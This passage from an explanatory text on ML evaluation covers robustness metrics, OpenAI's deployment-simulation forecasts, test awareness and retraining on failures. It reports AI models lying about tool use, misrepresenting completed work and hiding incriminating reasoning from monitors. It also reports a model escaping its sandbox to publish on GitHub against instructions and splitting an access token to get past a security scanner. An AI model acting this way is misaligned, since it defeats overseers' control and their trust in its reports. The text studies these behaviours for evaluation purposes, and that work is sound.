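But both classifiers were tested on the same images, so the developers can compare them image by image. Suppose both fail on 120 images, only the old one fails on 58, and only the new one fails on 30. Images that both get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in failure rates, which is 0.28 points. Its standard error is about √(58 + 30)/10,000, or 0.094 points, and the 95% interval is 0.10 to 0.46 points. The new classifier is probably better on this kind of input, but the developers should still look at the 30 new errors, because they could all be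 stop signs.

### Effective and relative robustness

Comparisons are harder when researchers want to know whether a training method improves robustness to distribution shift, because better accuracy on a shifted test set may just mean that the model is more accurate in general.

Taori and colleagues give an example with two models. Model A scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and model B scores 90% and 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points while A's drops by only 5, so accuracy on the shifted test alone isn't a good measure of robustness. The size of the drop isn't a good measure either, because a model that guesses at random does equally badly on both tests and has no drop.

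Their solution is to compare each model with what ordinary models of the same standard accuracy achieve. They call the difference effective robustness:

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁)

Here acc₁ is the model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β(acc₁) is the shifted-test accuracy predicted from acc₁. To find β, Taori and colleagues plotted the two accuracies for 78 models trained on ImageNet without any special method for robustness. They converted each accuracy x to its logit, ln(x/(1 − x)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and fitted a straight line. The fit was almost perfect for ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00 to two decimal places) but weaker for one set of video frames (r² = 0.83).

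The example doesn't give β, so suppose that ordinary models with 80% accuracy on the standard test get 70% on the shifted one, and that those with 90% get 84%. (These two points fit a logit line with a slope of one.) Model A's effective robustness is then 75 − 70 = +5 points, meaning it does better under the shift than its standard accuracy predicts. Model B's is 76 − 84 = −8 points, so it does worse than predicted.

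Relative robustness measures what a training method does to a particular model:

τ = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

where f is the model without the method and f′ is the same model with it. A useful method should make both ρ and τ positive, because each can be misleading without the other. With the same invented baseline, three methods might have these results:

| Scores without the method (standard/shifted) | Scores with it | τ | ρ with it | Interpretation |
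|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/70 | 90/84 | +14 | 0 | The model improved only as much as its higher standard accuracy predicts |
| 90/84 | 80/75 | −9 | +5 | The model got worse on both tests, but less than predicted on the shifted one |
| 80/70 | 80/75 | +5 | +5 | The method improved accuracy under the shift at no cost on the standard test |

Taori and colleagues saw the pattern in the second row in some adversarially trained networks. A developer choosing between two finished models for shifted conditions should compare their accuracy on the shifted inputs, which doesn't require ρ. Model B is one percentage point more accurate than model A on those inputs. If each model had been tested on a separate set of 10,000 images, the margin of error on that difference would be about 1.2 points.

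### Problems with the fitted baseline

The value of ρ depends on which standard test and which ordinary models researchers use to fit β. These choices matter most when they compare models trained on different data. For example, early versions of CLIP seemed to have exceptional effective robustness when researchers used ImageNet as the standard test and fit β to models trained on ImageNet.

Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of standard test can change which networks look more robust. They compared networks trained on ImageNet with CLIP networks trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC networks looked more robust when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet networks looked more robust when the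 standard test was made from YFCC photographs. In both cases, the networks whose training data didn't match the standard test scored lower on it, which lowered the baseline's prediction for the shifted test and so raised ρ.

Shi and colleagues therefore predicted shifted accuracy from two standard tests, one for each training set:

logit β = w₁ · logit(accuracy on test 1) + w₂ · logit(accuracy on test 2) + b

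With the new baseline, average effective robustness over four shifted tests fell from 5.96 points to 0.00 for CLIP networks trained on LAION, a collection of captioned web images, and from 2.59 to 0.77 for those trained on YFCC. An extra variable always improves a fit somewhat, but some of the improvements here were large. On ImageNet-R, which shows paintings, sculptures and other depictions of ImageNet objects, r² rose from 0.216 to 0.982 in the comparison with LAION. The new baseline also usually predicted the scores of networks not used to fit it better, although some LAION networks still scored 7.5 points above its prediction on ImageNet-R.

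This is good evidence that the apparent advantage of these CLIP networks came mostly from a mismatched baseline. Their accuracy on the shifted tests is still real and useful. The method also requires researchers to know what data each model was trained on, which they usually don't for commercial models. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) likewise found no clear linear trend across models trained on many different datasets.

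A straight line can also be the wrong shape for β. On ImageNet-A, for example, one line can't describe the networks on both sides of the bend at ResNet-50's accuracy. The trend can even reverse. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found real datasets on which models with higher standard accuracy did worse under the shift. On such datasets, researchers who keep only the models with the best standard scores will miss the ones that do best on the shifted test. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can cause this reversal. Researchers should therefore plot the results and check the fit before reporting ρ.

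Older test sets designed to differ from the training data may no longer do so for models trained on web images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore offers a replacement built from six new kinds of synthetic distortion, designed to be unfamiliar even to these models. The best models matched or beat the best human observers on it, so new distortions don't necessarily put models at a disadvantage to people.

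## Testing language models on real conversations

The road-sign developers can label a photograph once and use it to test every new classifier. Chatbot developers can collect real conversations, but the replies in them came from an old model. To test a new model, they have to generate new replies and judge each one.

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests. Developers often write such tests by hand or choose difficult prompts, so the scores don't show how often the model will fail in ordinary use.

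In June 2026, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published a method called deployment simulation for forecasting how often a model will fail after release. They take the openings of real past conversations, have an unreleased model write the next reply, and grade that reply. Because the openings are a random sample of real use, the share of bad replies serves as the forecast.

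### The five steps

Suppose model Y is in use and model X is the candidate to replace it.

1. **Sample openings.** The researchers draw user messages at random from Y's recent conversations. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. **Generate replies.** X writes the next reply to each opening, in an environment that resembles the real product.
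3. **Audit for new faults.** An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. **Forecast rates.** The researchers add any new faults to their list, fix the instructions for a grader for each one, and measure how often each fault occurs in X's replies.
5. **Check after release.** They run the same graders on X's real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

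For example, a user might ask GPT-5.2 for a spreadsheet formula, get one, and write back that it gives an error. The simulation keeps those three messages, drops GPT-5.2's second answer, and has GPT-5.4 write a new one. If GPT-5.4 falsely claims to have tested a corrected formula, the grader records this as misrepresenting completed work.

The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would react to the new model. In early experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

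Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or unsafe answers about self-harm. The other nine included lying about tools, inventing facts, and reasoning that mentions being tested. Another language model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading.

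To protect privacy, the researchers used only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They automatically removed account details and identifying information, and published only overall rates. They also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Temporary Chats, which users may well choose for sensitive subjects. The forecasts therefore apply only to the remaining conversations.

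### How accurate the forecasts were

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI publishes scores on these prompts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The scores cover nine categories of harmful content, so three releases give 27 changes in rates.

In 13 of these cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the five cases that only the simulation got right concerned extremism. No model failed on any of the challenging prompts in that category, so Challenging Prompts predicted no change. This is a weakness of a small set of hard prompts, but it also means that much of the simulation's lead came from one category. Over all 27 changes, the simulation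 was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

Only the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were blind. The researchers registered them before its release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026, the day before they first looked at the real rates. Four of the 13 large changes came with GPT-5.4. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of all four, compared with two for Challenging Prompts.

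OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures the error in a forecast rate by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller. A forecast of 15 per 100,000 is off by a factor of 1.5 if the real rate is 10 per 100,000. The median error across the GPT-5-series releases was 1.5×, and the worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

The researchers' main hypothesis was that the simulation would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than simply assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. They scored each forecast rate p against the K failures found in N real replies:

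−[ K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p) ] / N

A lower score means the forecast gave the observed count a higher probability. The simulation scored better than the "no change" forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Many rates barely changed between the two models, which made the "no change" forecast hard to beat. The simulation's forecast was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, and in three of the other nine.

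A few common faults largely determined the average score. The following rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple, but its error on fabricated facts slightly more than cancelled the advantage this gave it over the "no change" forecast. The simulation did worse overall, but the two forecasts would have roughly tied if calculator hacking were excluded.

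Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was that this fault would almost disappear, but it became about three times as common. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while assuming no change would have been too low by a factor of about three.

The simulation's forecasts were more accurate than those based on Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). This evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because the researchers corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the real rates. One correction improved the forecasts based on Challenging Prompts.

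### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people ask the new model different things, or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. If r(5.4 → 5.2) is the rate of a fault when GPT-5.4 replies to openings from GPT-5.2's conversations, then

forecast / real rate = [ r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4) ] × [ r(5.4 → 5.4) / real rate ]

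The left-hand bracket measures the effect of using older openings, and the right-hand bracket measures the effect of the environment, since a perfect simulation of GPT-5.4 on its own conversations would reproduce the real rate. These effects can partly cancel. For example, if the environment halves a rate and the older openings raise it by 50%, the forecast is only 25% too low.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from the real product's, and they have since fixed this.

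This is encouraging, because developers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the GPT-5-series releases were fairly similar to one another. A new product feature could change people's requests much more, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work then. They also found that fault rates often varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, so the most recent conversations may be the best to replay.

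OpenAI used the improved method before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. To check the method, it replayed GPT-5.5's conversations through GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, such as misrepresenting completed work. OpenAI then compared the new model's simulation with the old model's, so that any error common to both would largely cancel.

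From the comparison, OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that misrepresenting completed work would fall by about 30%. OpenAI tested each change at the 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests. With 20 categories and no real changes, about two would appear significant by chance.

OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but it couldn't check them fairly because it had since changed the simulation so much. Developers who want a track record need to keep the old simulation running long enough to check its forecasts.

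The measured rates can be wrong even when the forecast is accurate, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the later check. If a grader misses half of all cases of hate, both numbers will be half the true rate, and the forecast will still look accurate. OpenAI acknowledges that its grader for fabricated facts has relatively low precision, so many of the cases it flags may not be real. Several graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to judge whether it meant to deceive, so they will miss more deception if future models reason less openly.

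### Whether a model can tell that it is a test

A model that recognises a safety test may not behave as it would in use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that this has already affected the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a large training run in which the rate of test awareness rose from 2% in an early version of the model to 20.6% in a late one. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also recognise safety tests.

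Williams and colleagues measured test awareness in three ways with GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Real use | Simulation | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The model's reasoning considers how someone will grade or monitor it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

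The separate copy relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Its false alarms in real use mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. Several of the traditional tests were ordinary maths and coding exams, where it may not matter much if the model recognises the test. Recognition is more worrying in the alignment tests, where GPT-5.2 reasoned about grading or monitoring in at least 62% of samples.

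In the forum discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues, a reader asked whether the conversations that make a model suspect a test are also the ones that matter most for safety. The average rates don't show this, because a rate of 0.007% could still include many of the few dangerous conversations. Someone replied that one trigger is a tool returning an error or a file changing unexpectedly. They suggested that this is why models suspected a test less often in the simulation than in real use, since the main simulation didn't use simulated tools.

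An unrealistic test can make a model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent had to decide how to respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six behaved worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect, and correct and incorrect descriptions changed its behavior in opposite directions.

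Researchers can avoid these distortions by replaying real conversations or by writing more realistic tests, which can cover rare situations on purpose. Ivanov developed a set of alignment tests called LURE and reports that they are indistinguishable from real conversations.

### Simulating tools for agents

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by editing files, running programs or searching the web. One coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls, and their results depend on files and services that may have changed since the original session. Developers also can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, because it could cause the harm they are trying to predict.

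Williams and colleagues had another language model produce the tools' responses. They used about 120,000 coding sessions between OpenAI employees and GPT-5.4, had GPT-5.5 take over for the final turn, and used GPT-5.4 to simulate the tools. The tool simulator could draw on:

- the original session, so that it could repeat a result when GPT-5.5 made the same tool call
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands
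- a searchable database of tool calls and responses from other sessions
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a GPT-5.4-based judge a real and a simulated version of the final turn and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. A judge that can't tell the difference would pick it 50% of the time. The researchers had improved the instructions for both the tool simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so this was a fairly demanding test. A stronger judge might still notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed. When OpenAI later used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it picked simulated turns by GPT-5.6 Sol 42% of the time.

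The tool-based simulation predicted more serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored real use by its employees. The prediction was a useful success, although some of the replayed openings came from sessions with a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which a developer wouldn't have before starting internal use.

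OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a larger comparison on 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's turns and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for this reduction is about 30% to 69%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol.

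Test awareness could explain some of the improvement. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That check covers only suspicions that a model writes down. OpenAI doesn't treat the 0.76% rate as a fair comparison for Astra because the original sessions came from several models. It relies more on how often the judge picked Astra's simulated turn, which was 42.6% of the time.

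The monitor may also have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than Sol's, because it relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the monitor caught all of Sol's serious faults but only half of Astra's, the true counts would be 73 for Sol and 68 for Astra, which is almost no improvement. Nobody has shown that the difference in detection is that large, but the reliability of the measured reduction depends on the reliability of the monitor.

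Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for deception, ran Astra through its own scenarios and found that the model voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Because this awareness was so common and Apollo had only three days for testing, it concluded that low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. Replaying employees' sessions produced much less test awareness, which is a good reason to use replays alongside such scenarios.

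### WildChat as a public substitute

Researchers who can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to the release of their conversations with identifying details removed.

Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations through each of three models and compared the fault rates with those in real use. The WildChat rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for rates from recent ChatGPT conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault in real use 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. WildChat is therefore accurate enough to separate common faults from rare ones, but not to reliably detect a small difference between two models.

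Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and 19 categories. They found that 95% of the estimates from WildChat were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is a wide range, but the real rates varied by a factor of about 10,000. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about its real rate, although the original conversations were with models from years earlier.

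WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger on six faults connected with agents than on the other categories. These faults include lying about tools and claiming to work in the background. WildChat's conversations are mostly short exchanges without tools. In the sample, about 67% had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. An auditor could therefore use WildChat to check a chatbot for hate or self-harm advice, but it would work poorly for checking a coding agent.

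Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6× to 4.0×. The increase was mostly in faults that depend on what the model knew, such as concealed uncertainty, for which the error roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They collected replies from 15 models by four companies to 10,000 prompts, and had GPT-5.4 decide whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations. The WildChat and Petri rankings of those 11 models were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.97).

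This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more cautious explanation, that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common problems such as made-up facts, which would show up in both tests. Another concern is that the judge is an OpenAI model and may favour other OpenAI models. Replacing it with OpenAI's older o3 hardly changed the ranking, but the two judges may share this bias, so a judge from a different developer would be a better check.

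### Failures that only appeared in use

OpenAI says deployment simulation can't be expected to measure faults that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. Larger samples or stratified sampling could lower that limit, but only for faults that the replayed conversations can trigger. A model with a new ability may fail in situations that its predecessors never reached.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. It had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI then gave a limited number of employees access to the model and monitored what happened.

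In one task, the model took part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post the results only to the company's Slack chat, but the contest rules asked for a submission on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, which was meant to block outside access, then found one and published its result on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

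In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the whole token was never visible to the scanner. It wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get around the scanner. A monitor that checks one action at a time can miss such a plan because each step may look acceptable.

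OpenAI's existing tests hadn't revealed these behaviours. The company paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions and added a monitor that reads the whole session and can stop it. To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access and saw no serious attempts to get around the safeguards over the next several weeks.

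This is the company's own account, and it gives no failure rates. The replay covered only tasks with known problems, so it shows little about how the safeguards would handle a new kind of problem. But the incidents are strong evidence that a test suite built around earlier models can miss serious faults in a more persistent model.

Deployment simulation might have missed the sandbox escape too. The tool simulator would have had to reproduce a weakness that nobody knew about and keep its responses consistent through an hour of attempts. During limited internal use, the model ran in the real sandbox, and monitoring gave OpenAI a chance to stop it.

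Once a model is in use, its developer can search all its transcripts for rare events instead of sampling them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for cases in which Anthropic's models had reached the open internet. Anthropic flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for closer review, and used its own models and tools for examining their internal workings to establish what had happened. A fault that occurs once in 10 million transcripts would appear about 48 times in 481 million, so a search could find it if the filter recognised it. Few other developers could run a search on this scale. Anthropic also didn't find one of the incidents, which happened in January, until August.

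## Repairing failures by adding training data

Once developers have found a group of failures, they can collect more examples of the same kind and retrain the model on them. This can do more harm than good if they misjudge the cause, or if retraining makes the model worse on other inputs.

### Finding the cause

More foggy photographs will help the road-sign classifier only if a lack of them caused the problem. The training data might instead contain foggy signs with wrong labels, or the classifier might rely on a spurious feature, such as the colour of the sky.

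To check for missing data, the developers can train versions of the classifier on 50, 100 and 200 foggy photographs. If the error on other foggy images falls steadily, more photographs will probably reduce it further. To check for wrong labels, they can have two people relabel a few hundred foggy training images. If many labels are wrong, the developers should correct them before collecting new data.

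Researchers can check for a spurious feature by removing it and seeing whether accuracy recovers. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) did this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* with Waterbirds, a set of pictures made by pasting birds onto photographs of land or water. They trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and 95% of the training pictures showed a bird on the matching background. The network got only 73.8% right on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. When the same birds were on plain grey, its accuracy on the harder type of bird was 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds.

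So the network had learned to recognise the birds, but it also relied on the backgrounds, which caused errors. Fixing this required training pictures in which the background suggested the wrong answer, such as waterbirds on land. More pictures of waterbirds on water would not have fixed it, because the background in them matches the bird.

Some failures have no remedy in training. If the fog hides a sign completely, the image doesn't contain the answer.

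### Splitting the images and retraining

Before retraining, the developers divide their foggy images into a repair part, which they may train on, and a held-out part. As before, all images of the same sign go into the same part.

The held-out part should include foggy images that the old classifier got right. A test made only of the old classifier's errors would be biased against it, as ImageNet-A was against ResNet-50, and almost any new version would look like an improvement.

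The developers then collect more foggy images from many roads and cameras, and retrain the classifier on these and the older training data. They include the older data because training on fog changes parameters that the classifier also uses for clear images. If they trained it only on foggy images, the loss function would not penalize errors on clear ones, and the classifier could get worse at them, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

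Finally, they test the new classifier on three sets of images:

- the held-out foggy images, to see whether the repair worked on signs it hasn't trained on
- the original test set, to see whether it broke anything
- a fresh random sample from the cars, which reflects current conditions and may contain new failures that nobody has thought of.

### When a successful repair makes the model worse

Suppose retraining cuts the error in fog from 40% to 12%. Fog appears in 2% of images, so overall accuracy gains

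0.02 × (40 − 12) = 0.56 percentage points

But suppose the error on the other 98% of images rises from 1% to 1.7%. That costs

0.98 × 0.7 ≈ 0.69 percentage points

The new classifier is therefore slightly worse overall, with about 19,060 errors a day instead of 17,800. The developers would miss this if they tested the classifier only on fog, where it makes 70% fewer errors.

They could also miss it in the fresh sample. On 10,000 random images, the old classifier would make about 178 errors and the new one about 191, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The separate tests are more informative. On 9,800 clear images, errors would rise from about 98 to 167, which is too large an increase to be due to chance.

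With these numbers, the new version is still worth having if an error in fog is more than about 1.2 times as dangerous as one in clear weather. The developers could also use the new version when the car detects fog and the old one otherwise. If the fog detector were perfect, this would reduce the errors to about 12,200 a day. Alternatively, they can retrain with a smaller share of foggy images, or look at which clear images the new version gets wrong and add more like those.

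### Training on questions written to fool a model

Developers can collect more inputs of the kind that failed, or they can use adversarial data collection, where people write inputs to fool the current model. Inputs written this way concentrate on what the model gets wrong, so each one might improve the model more.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested this in an experiment with 984 online workers, 741 of whom wrote questions. Answering a question meant selecting words from a short passage. The researchers randomly assigned the writers to fool the language model BERT, to fool another model, ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model involved. Everyone received the same base pay, and those trying to fool a model earned an extra 15 cents for each question it got wrong.

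The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. The first contained questions that BERT got wrong. The second contained random questions from the people who had tried to fool BERT, whether or not they had succeeded, and the third contained ordinary questions. The sets had the same number of questions about each passage. For example, if BERT got three of the five questions about a passage wrong, each set included three questions about that passage.

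Training on the questions that had fooled BERT helped on other adversarial tests. On three earlier sets of questions that people had written to fool models, it improved RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, by 6.2 to 9.3 percentage points over training on ordinary questions. (The paper's table of scores implies slightly larger gains, of 6.3 to 10.2 points.)

The results were usually worse on 12 datasets from other sources. Training on ordinary questions gave BERT significantly better scores on nine of them, by more than 10 points on six. On biomedical questions, for example, BERT gave exactly the right answer 35.1% of the time after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on the ones that had fooled it. Training on adversarial questions often gave better scores on a dataset called DROP, but its creators had also collected it adversarially.

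One likely reason is that trying to fool a model changes what people ask. In samples of 1,130 questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at questions about dates, so the writers had little reason to ask them. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT then has fewer examples of a common type of question to learn from.

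Training on a random sample of the questions people wrote to fool the model usually gave better results than training on only the questions that had fooled it, both on adversarial tests and on the 12 other datasets. For the road-sign classifier, this suggests collecting all kinds of foggy images instead of only the ones it misclassifies.

Mixing in older data removed much of the harm. The researchers trained RoBERTa on the random adversarial sample combined with 23,100 existing questions. This model scored higher on three of the 12 datasets than one trained with ordinary questions in place of the adversarial sample. It scored lower on the other nine, by at most 3.3 points on eight and by 5.4 points on one.

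### What changes over twenty rounds

Kaushik and colleagues collected their adversarial questions in a single round, against fixed models. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when people keep writing adversarial examples as the model improves.

To make this affordable, the researchers used only ten paragraphs. Workers wrote statements about a paragraph, and a model had to decide whether each statement followed from it. The researchers compared three methods, each with 20 rounds of 550 statements. In the first, workers wrote without a model. In the second, they tried to fool a model that never changed, and in the third, they tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Other workers checked the labels, leaving about 7,000 to 7,700 statements per method.

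The test set had about 980 statements that researchers had written without trying to fool a model. Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but its benefits soon levelled off. After 20 rounds, RoBERTa trained with the updated model's data got 15.6% of the test statements wrong. This was 26% fewer errors than with ordinary data, which implies an error rate of about 21% for ordinary data. People got 6.8% wrong.

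Repeated rounds may help because retraining makes the model harder to fool in the same way, so workers have to find new weaknesses. Against a fixed model, a worker can earn bonuses from one weakness again and again, which fills the data with variations on the same problem. Consistent with this, the share of statements that fooled the updated model fell over time, while it stayed roughly constant for the fixed one. The statements written against the updated model also became more complex and used a slightly wider range of word combinations.

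Updating the model explains only part of the benefit, though. When Wallace and colleagues trained a different model, ALBERT, on the final datasets, its error rate was 16.9% with ordinary data, 15.4% with data from the fixed model and 14.2% with data from the updated one. More than half of the improvement over ordinary data came without updating. Small sets of difficult and varied examples may be hard to learn from, so adversarial data might help only once there is enough of it.

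The two experiments conflict less than they seem. Wallace and colleagues tested mainly on new statements about the same ten paragraphs. On two tests with other texts, none of the three methods did noticeably better than the others or than the model they all started from. So neither experiment found that adversarial data generally helps on unfamiliar text. The experiments also used very different amounts of data per text. The updated model had about 690 statements per paragraph, while the BERT sets of Kaushik and colleagues had only about three questions per passage.

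Adversarial statements also cost about twice as much as ordinary ones, since people take longer to write and check them. Wallace and colleagues still consider them better value in the long run, because ordinary data had stopped helping. A developer with a narrow task and enough money for many rounds has a good reason to try adversarial data. Ordinary data is the safer choice for a developer with only a few thousand examples and varied inputs.

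### Choosing which failures to train on

Training on every failure equally may waste effort on problems that are rare or impossible to fix. *Learning What to Fail On* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used a contextual bandit to choose between groups of failures. This type of algorithm repeatedly picks from several options, using information about each, and learns from the results.

Their task was again to decide how two sentences are related. A language model wrote new sentence pairs, and the researchers kept those that the model under repair got wrong and whose labels three other language models all agreed on. They then grouped similar failures automatically. The bandit looked at properties of each group, such as its size and average loss, and selected groups for retraining. After each round, it received a reward of

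G = robustness gain − β₁ · forgetting − β₂ · data used

Robustness gain is the improvement on a validation set of hard examples, and forgetting is any loss of accuracy on ordinary ones. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much forgetting and extra data, respectively, reduce the reward. The reward applies the comparison from the fog example to the choice of training data.

The method improved RoBERTa on three test sets, and the researchers repeated the experiment with parts of the method changed:

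| Examples used for retraining | SNLI | Adversarial NLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 88.48% | 75.04% | 54.67% |
| Random groups of failures | 89.70% | 76.50% | 66.20% |
| Groups with the highest loss | 91.02% | 78.45% | 69.68% |
| Groups chosen by the bandit | 92.60% | 80.95% | 71.99% |
| The bandit's choices, without the original training data | 90.54% | 79.12% | 69.21% |

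The choice of groups clearly mattered, and so did keeping the original data. But on MultiNLI, random groups gave about two-thirds of the total gain, so much of it may not depend on targeting failures. For RoBERTa trained on ordinary paraphrases, the paper reports a MultiNLI score of 50.01% in one comparison and 68.42% in another. If the higher figure is the right baseline, training on selected failures added less than 4 points.

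The best proportion of old and new data is also uncertain. The paper's formula uses four generated examples for every original one, but the description of a later experiment reverses the ratio. Since a language model wrote all the new examples, the results don't show how well the bandit would choose between failures from real use.

### Repairing a deployed model automatically

Pioneer Agent (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026), a system from the company Fastino Labs, automates most of the repair procedure for small language models. A larger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the log of the small model's failures, sorts them into groups and decides which ones training could fix. Before building a training set, it tests the deployed model on new inputs of each kind to check that the weakness is real.

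The new training set usually has three parts:

- 40–60% corrected failures
- 25–35% hard negatives, which look like the failures but have a different right answer
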